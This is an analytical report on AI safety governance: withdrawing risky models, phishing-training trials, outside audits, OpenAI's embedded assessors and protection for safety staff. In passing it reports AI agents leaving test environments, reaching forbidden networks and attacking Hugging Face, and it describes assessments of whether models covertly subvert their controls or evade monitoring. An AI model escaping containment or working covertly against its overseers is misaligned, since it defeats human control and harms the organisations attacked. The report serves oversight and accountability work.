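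When a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, staff may restart it to meet a recovery time objective before they have fixed the problem. The developer should instead set a deadline for deciding what to do. For example, an executive could have 24 hours to choose between keeping the model offline, offering a substitute and restoring the model with restrictions. A decision to keep the model offline until further notice would meet this deadline.

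The approval rules for prompts also suit models. An on-call engineer should be able to restore an earlier approved version, but bringing back a withdrawn model should require the same approval as a new release. The risk officer described in the EU Code of Practice could give this approval and, as with paused training runs, should write down the conditions for approval when the model goes offline.

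The government decided whether Fable 5 stayed offline. This has an advantage, because a developer loses money while its model is offline, but outsiders bear much of the risk if it returns too early. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

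The government's procedure offered few safeguards against a mistake. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department can also reimpose the controls if circumstances change, so neither Anthropic nor its customers can plan for another suspension. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. At a minimum, an authority should tell the developer which fault to fix and which test would show that it is fixed.

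Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The draft criteria are how much ability a method gives an attacker, how many tasks it helps with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the method. Such a scale could help companies and governments agree on when to withdraw a model. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. However, the developers drafting the scale have an interest in high thresholds for withdrawal.

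### Harm from withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model can harm the people who depend on it. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who talks to a model every evening may be distressed if it suddenly disappears or answers in a different tone. Security staff who use a model to find flaws lose it at the same time as attackers, who may find another model sooner than they do.

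Users' dependence on a model is a good argument against withdrawing it abruptly for a minor fault. The argument is weaker when the fault endangers those users, as sycophancy did. Their dependence made the faulty version more dangerous because they were more likely to follow its advice.

A developer with a safe substitute ready can justify withdrawing a model on much weaker suspicions of misuse. As a rough example, suppose that keeping a model offline costs its users $2 million a day, and that misuse of the model could cause $1 billion of damage, which withdrawal would prevent. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance of such misuse is above 0.2% a day. A safe substitute that meets 80% of users' needs reduces the cost to $400,000 a day and the threshold to 0.04%. If attackers could get the same help from other models, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5, withdrawal prevents less damage and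 the threshold rises again.

Figures like these leave out distress and lost trust, and a developer will rarely know the probability of misuse. But whatever the true numbers are, a well-tested substitute reduces the losses from withdrawing a model, so a developer that prepares for outages also makes it easier to take a dangerous model offline.

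## Staff training: what trials with thousands of employees found

A developer's substitute model and recovery plan depend on staff who recognise a problem and know what they may do about it. Data protection, IT security and business continuity therefore all include training. Some of the strongest evidence on whether training works concerns phishing, the use of emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In two trials with thousands of employees, training against phishing helped very little in one and did harm in the other.

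### What established practice and EU law require

The GDPR includes staff awareness and training among the data protection officer's tasks. For IT security, NIST's guide SP 800-50 explains how to build a learning programme that changes behaviour. Risk Academy's *NIST SP 800-50r1 focuses on building federal cybersecurity and privacy learning programs* lists the guide's parts, which include awareness campaigns, practical exercises and role-based training. Role-based training teaches people what their own job requires, so an engineer who administers access to model weights learns different things from someone who answers customers. Continuity staff rely more on exercises, such as restoring a service from its backup, which might reveal that the only person with the password is away.

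The AI Act's own training duty has applied since February 2025. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff (SpringLex, *Article 4 AI literacy*). An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), softened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

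KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies must still act but do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. The old wording required only best efforts, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. However, a company that offered a course can now more easily answer the objection that its staff learned little.

Article 4 may not cover some of the staff who need training most. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amending law kept the Act's exemption for research and testing. A developer could therefore argue that Article 4 excludes people who only test unreleased models. Developers that signed the EU Code of Practice have a broader commitment to promote a healthy risk culture.

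### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. In eight of the months from January to October 2023, the organisation sent one fake email to each of 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office workers. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test.

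The organisation randomly assigned its employees to five groups of about 3,950 people. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either gave general advice or explained the email they had just fallen for. Companies call this embedded training because the lesson immediately follows the mistake.

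The control group matters because some emails are much more convincing than others. A request to reset an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a message about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything.

Training reduced the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to about 14%), so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked. If an attacker sends such an email to 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it.

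UC San Diego Health also requires a security course every year. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. This evidence is weaker because there was no untrained group for comparison, and a benefit that never faded would produce the same result. Ho and colleagues consider such a lasting benefit unlikely, since earlier studies found that people's quiz scores returned to their old level within about five months.

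The effect is small partly because few people read the lessons. People closed between 37% and 51% of them immediately, depending on the type of lesson, and completed only 24% overall. Those who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had received one without finishing it, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that employees who finished a static lesson showed no such advantage. However, an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may be more careful than those who finish a static one.

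### The ETH Zurich study

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 randomly chosen employees of a large company with logistics, finance, transport and IT businesses. Over 15 months from July 2019, each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as entering a password on the fake website.

The researchers divided the employees into 12 groups to test three measures at once. Some employees saw a short warning above each fake email, some saw a detailed one, and others saw none. Half got a training page after a dangerous action. Half always heard whether an email they had reported was malicious, while the others heard back only if the email was harmless.

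The table converts the results of both trials into shares of the simulated emails. The Zurich percentages assume groups of equal size, which is very nearly true.

| Measure | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson after a click, San Diego | Clicks | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Training page, Zurich | Clicks | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Training page, Zurich | Dangerous actions | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Short warning, Zurich | Clicks | 10.1% | 3.6% |
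| Detailed warning, Zurich | Clicks | 10.1% | 3.3% |

The group with the training page took 27% more dangerous actions than the group without it. A false sense of security may explain this. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the employees who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 people asked completed the questionnaire, so the explanation is tentative. Reading the page was optional, and Lain and colleagues did not test compulsory training.

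Warnings reduced clicks by about two thirds, far more than training did in either trial. The figure may be too high, because the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so employees could learn that a warning meant a test. Even so, warning employees while they are deciding whether to click seems more worthwhile than training them after they have clicked.

### Later studies

According to Ho and colleagues, the Zurich group's smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training slightly reduced later failures, but that emails threatening consequences for the next failure worked equally well. The benefit may therefore come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

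*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. Clicking and then seeing the training page also seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, although pages that urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this effect. The study was not a randomised trial, so these estimates depend on how well the statistical model separates the effect of an earlier click from these lasting differences.

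*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, attributing a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months to simulated emails and immediate feedback. Because the San Diego emails differed so much, such a fall is convincing only if a comparable untrained group did not also improve. The study also found that during onboarding phases new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing. This is a good reason to train people in their first week and limit their access until then, especially since a new employee at xAI changed Grok's instructions without asking.

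### Employees who report what they see

Training people to report suspicious emails may be more useful than training them never to click. In the Zurich study, about 10% of the reports came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those told they were right reported more often afterwards.

The company could manage the volume of reports. About 68% of them were correct, and software dealt with most of the rest, leaving the IT staff roughly 1.5 emails a day to check. Employees were much worse at reporting their own mistakes. Only 6% of those who had taken a dangerous action and seen no training page immediately reported the email.

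A single report is enough to alert the company to an attack that needs only one click to succeed. Office workers in the Zurich study reported 22% of the fake emails. If ten such workers receive the same email and act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92%, compared with about 53% if only three receive it.

The result applies only partly to a model developer. A phishing campaign reaches many people at once, but perhaps only one researcher looks at the log showing that an agent contacted a forbidden server, so the developer needs each person who sees such an incident to report it almost every time.

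### What a developer can conclude

Both trials suggest that a developer protecting model weights should assume someone will click a phishing link, and choose controls that still work afterwards. Ho and colleagues recommend physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve access to the weights, so one compromised account should not be enough to reach them.

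Neither trial took place at an AI company, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to software companies. Engineers might recognise a fake email more easily than shop staff. However, the Zurich emails imitated mass campaigns, whereas an attacker who wants model weights can research one engineer and write a message for that person.

The trials are also poor evidence about other kinds of training. Phishing deceives people who are busy with something else. An evaluator who has seen an agent leave its test environment has already noticed the problem, but needs to know whom to call, who can stop the test, and that raising the alarm will not harm their career. OpenAI's staff noticed such behaviour in May 2026, and the tests continued. A short exercise may help people more with escalating problems than with spotting deception, because it is easier to learn whom to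 contact and when to stop a test than to stay constantly suspicious, but neither trial tested this.

### A programme for five roles

The programme below is also an inference from the trials and from the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In each exercise, the person practises a decision they may really have to make.

| Role | Realistic exercise | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A log contains a planted sign that an agent has reached a forbidden network | Share who report it, and minutes until they do |
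| Evaluators | A test environment has a harmless but deliberate gap in its isolation | Share of gaps found before the test starts |
| On-call responders | An alert arrives at night and the usual manager does not answer | Minutes until someone pauses the job and informs the right people |
| Release approvers | An application for release contains a flawed test result | Share of planted flaws they question, and sound applications they wrongly reject |
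| Directors | A popular model may be dangerous, and the evidence is incomplete | Time to a decision, and whether they write down conditions for a restart |

A change in a model's capabilities is a better reason to repeat these exercises than a fixed annual date. If a new model can work unsupervised for a whole day instead of an hour, the people who test it face a new risk immediately. A developer can use the trigger points it already sets for repeating model tests, and have staff do a short exercise before they get access to the changed model. Between changes, a brief drill every few months would help staff remember the procedure.

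Exercises can themselves cause trouble. The company in the Zurich study had to cancel a fake email from its chief executive because it created confusion. A staged escape could draw security staff away from a real one, so at least one senior responder should know about it and be able to stop it. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their results would not affect their employment. Developers should do the same, because people who fear for their jobs may hide the mistakes the company most needs to hear about.

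### Measuring the effect

Attendance is easy to count but not very informative. On average, 84% of the employees in San Diego were up to date with the compulsory course, but being up to date did not predict how they handled the emails. NIST acknowledges that the effects of training are hard to measure. Reporting rate and time to escalation come closer to measuring what a developer wants, as long as it also counts false alarms, because staff will report everything if managers reward only the number of reports.

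Drills also differ in difficulty, as phishing emails do. A developer that runs an easy drill in spring and a hard one in autumn could wrongly conclude that its staff have got worse. It can avoid this by preparing both drills in advance and giving half the staff the hard one first.

A developer could run its own trial by training a random half of its researchers and evaluators now and the other half six months later, and giving everyone the same drill in between. Suppose 60% of untrained staff report a planted sign. The developer would need about 80 people in each group, which a large company can manage, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. To detect an improvement as small as the one in San Diego, with one test per person, it would need about 6,000 in each group. A small developer could pool its results with others that run the same drill.

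## Independent checks: the White House Accord and OpenAI's outside assessors

A developer that designs its own drills and tests also grades the results. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this one-page document, they accepted that outsiders should check their controls too. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced which outside assessors it would give access to and on what terms.

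### The four layers of the accord

National Law Review describes the accord as a system of four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that determines whether these controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems they find
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems
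- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports and ensures that the company acts on them

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no supervising agency, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission might still punish a company that breaks a public promise. Enforcement would work best against obvious breaches, such as failing to hire an auditor. A company that hired an auditor but showed it very little could argue that it had kept its word.

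The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should work, whether anyone publishes the results or what the board committee must do about a serious finding. The Cato Institute sees an advantage in letting companies choose an auditor without a government licence, because rigid rules could hold back innovation. That is a good reason to leave testing methods open, since they change quickly, but a weaker reason to leave independence undefined. For example, a rule that an auditor may not own shares in the company it audits would not need updating for each new model.

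### The three lines model

In the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, the first line manages the risks, the second monitors and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, examines both and reports to the board.

Suppose a developer forbids anyone to start a hacking test before checking that the test environment is isolated. The evaluators who run the check are the first line. The second line is a risk officer who decides what counts as a sufficient check and can object to an exception. The third line is an internal auditor who, some months later, picks 20 past tests, looks for evidence of the check in each and asks why it is missing in three.

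The accord's internal controls belong to the first line, and its internal team comes closest to the third. The external auditor is outside all three lines, and the board committee receives the reports. No layer clearly matches the second line, so a company could follow the accord without anyone whose job is to challenge a release beforehand. The EU Code of Practice fills this gap with a separate risk officer.

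The internal team's position in the company also matters. If the head of research sets the team's budget and decides on its promotions, the team is part of the third line only in name.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues for a proper third line of defense. He reasons that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, that developers have trouble preventing harm from a model after release, and that they do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. An internal audit team independent of senior management could find practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk than executives who want to release the model would, and take concerns from staff.

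Such a team might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who asked every team for its reports of unexpected network access could have connected the May warning with the July outage. But the audit would have had to happen between late May and early July, and a team that visits each department once a year would probably have come too late.

Schuett concedes three limits of internal audit. Researchers have to spend time collecting documents and answering questions instead of working on the model. Senior management can capture the audit team, for example by influencing whom it hires or what it examines. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. An auditor from a bank would know how to test access rights but might not notice that an evaluation underestimates a model's abilities.

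These limits are manageable, though reducing one can increase another. Former researchers on an audit team would understand the tests but may be reluctant to criticise their old colleagues. Pairing a researcher with a professional auditor would help with both expertise and independence. Schuett argues, mainly from practice in other industries, that internal audit is a sensible first step, but does not measure how many AI incidents it prevents.

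### What OpenAI's assessors may examine

External assessors can bring skills and independence that an internal team lacks. In an earlier post on outside testing, OpenAI described them as protection against "self-confirmation". On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord.

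The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on Apollo's and Transluce's announcements and on the passages from OpenAI's post that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Contact with OpenAI staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports, subject to redaction |
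| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's description mentions none | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers who can provide context | One report, subject to redaction, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons from the work as it progresses |

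According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of Apollo's staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, compared with six weeks for Transluce's assignment. They will examine whether training encourages a model to subvert its controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether this has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. That is a total of 18 working days, compared with about 500 for six people working full time for four months.

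OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo will have difficulty checking it because it cannot inspect the data OpenAI withholds.

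METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run and can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needed an agreed scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an assessor's working conditions. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can read models' raw reasoning, a selection of internal tests and the safety case documents. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also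 receives the unredacted report, much as the accord envisages.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. thezvi compares this to contract work, and the comparison is fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run should not also certify it.

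### The right to describe a redaction

Assessors' rights to publish have improved during 2026. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the assessors found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

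Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can state publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then learn that some evidence is missing and how much it matters, though they may still not see it.

The review of the monitoring system is also the best evidence so far that outside access is worth the effort. In three weeks, two people found weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed or not yet fixed. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and an ordinary audit would include a follow-up visit to check them.

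### Critics of the November programme

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, calls the scope of the assessments very narrow. She says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what the investigation covers.

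OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, the company's frontier assurances lead, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. CNA cites a Reuters report that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to competitors, which is a legitimate reason for caution. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

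A hypothetical example shows how much the rule on conversations matters. Suppose ten of a developer's 1,000 employees know about a serious problem, and an assessor interviews 30 people. If the assessor chooses them at random, there is about a 26% chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. The chance could be zero if the company chooses them, even in good faith, because managers will naturally suggest the people who know the official process best.

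Letting employees approach the assessor in confidence works much better than random interviews. If each of the ten has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the assessor has an 89% chance of hearing about the problem. If having to involve the company reduces each person's chance to 2%, the assessor's chance falls to 18%. A developer could therefore gain more from letting any employee speak to assessors confidentially than from adding names to the approved list.

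Access to messages is harder to grant because messages contain trade secrets and personal matters as well as evidence about safety. As a compromise, the assessor could choose the search terms and an internal auditor could run the search, then tell the assessor how many results the company withheld and why.

The programme falls short of "employee-like access", and Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The programme compares better with the accord, which sets no minimum for access. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo and METR mainly investigate models, while Transluce investigates tests of models. Any of them could miss the kind of poor escalation that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

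Even Apollo's narrower questions may remain unanswered. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale researchers thought the limits on its access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would still be useful if OpenAI's board treated it as a reason to grant more access, but harmful if OpenAI presented it as a finding of no problems.

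### The disputed fate of the preparedness team

Outside assessors depend on people inside the company who can examine risks freely and tell them where to look. Two disputes in 2026 raised doubts about whether people at OpenAI could do this.

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

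Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the individual risks. This could be an improvement if it puts specialists closer to the models. Under the three lines model, their independence depends largely on whether they also have to deliver the models they assess. Reporting to a head of safety rather than a head of product gives them some protection. Somebody still has to look at the risks together, because a model that is moderately dangerous in each of two fields may be more dangerous when someone combines them.

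The team had lost its leader before. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had moved its head of preparedness to a job focused on AI reasoning, although the company said he would continue to work on safety. Reorganisations are normal at a fast-growing company, but they are less worrying if the board committee must approve any change to who assesses severe risks.

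### Three dismissals in October 2026

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that OpenAI gave how he had communicated with METR as the reason, but only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

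Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing intellectual property. The three employees said in an open letter, cited in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

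OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also said they agreed with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models and remained committed to outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organisation.

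Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons, since employment matters are private and a detailed account could reveal the information it wants to protect. But even if the dismissals were justified, the uncertainty means that employees facing a difficult question from an assessor now have to wonder whether an honest answer could end their careers. In the earlier example, such fears reduced the assessor's chance of hearing about the problem from 89% to 18%.

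A developer could reduce this fear by giving its contact persons written rules on what they may share and keeping a record of what they share. Before dismissing one of them, it could have an internal auditor or the board committee review the evidence and check that the decision is not retaliation. The GDPR protects data protection officers from dismissal for doing their job, and people who work with safety assessors need similar protection.

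### Legal protection for staff who raise concerns

California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

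However, the protection depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. SB 53 might therefore protect Korbak's internal warnings if they met its standard of danger, but it probably would not protect his conversations with METR.

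The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and signatories of the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. These rules also focus mainly on reports within the company and to authorities. Governments should extend the protection to conversations with any assessor the company has formally admitted if they want developers to rely on outside assessors. The extension could exclude material unrelated to safety, such as business plans.

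### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A developer can also ask an accredited body to certify its AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published in 2023, applies the management-system cycle of ISO 27001 to AI. The developer defines which activities the management system covers and must assess how its AI systems affect people. Auditors examine documents, interview staff and inspect a sample of the work. The certificate normally lasts three years, during which auditors return for regular surveillance audits.

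An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like one for ISO 27001, is evidence that the company runs this cycle, not that any particular model is safe. Auditors do not normally try to extract dangerous abilities from a model, and the standard doesn't limit how capable a model may be. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, but its models still broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests in 2026. This doesn't prove that the certificate was undeserved, since a sound management system can contain a faulty control. A customer should ask which activities the certificate covers, particularly whether they include training and testing before release.

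OpenAI lists ISO 42001 in its Frontier Governance Framework among the standards that inform its approach. This is a weaker claim than being certified, because no outsider has to confirm that the standard influenced OpenAI's approach.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028

Certification and OpenAI's assessments are voluntary, so a developer can narrow, postpone or end them. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. This requirement lets auditors check whether the problems found the year before have been fixed, which METR and Redwood had not yet been able to do. It also reduces the competitive disadvantage of openness, because a developer that accepts a demanding audit no longer has to worry that its rivals will have none.

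Making audits mandatory would not by itself solve the problems of OpenAI's programme. An auditor who may speak only to approved employees would still learn little. The company could also still choose and pay the auditor, as companies commonly do for their financial accounts, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Requiring companies to change auditors every few years would weaken this incentive, although a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works.

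Auditors can reasonably check once a year whether a company follows its escalation rules, separates duties and repairs known faults. But a dangerous new model may appear a month after they leave, so developers also need outside assessments at trigger points like those in the EU Code of Practice. Until 2028, voluntary programmes can show which kinds of access lead to findings, but only if assessors publish what they asked for and did not get, as Transluce plans to do.
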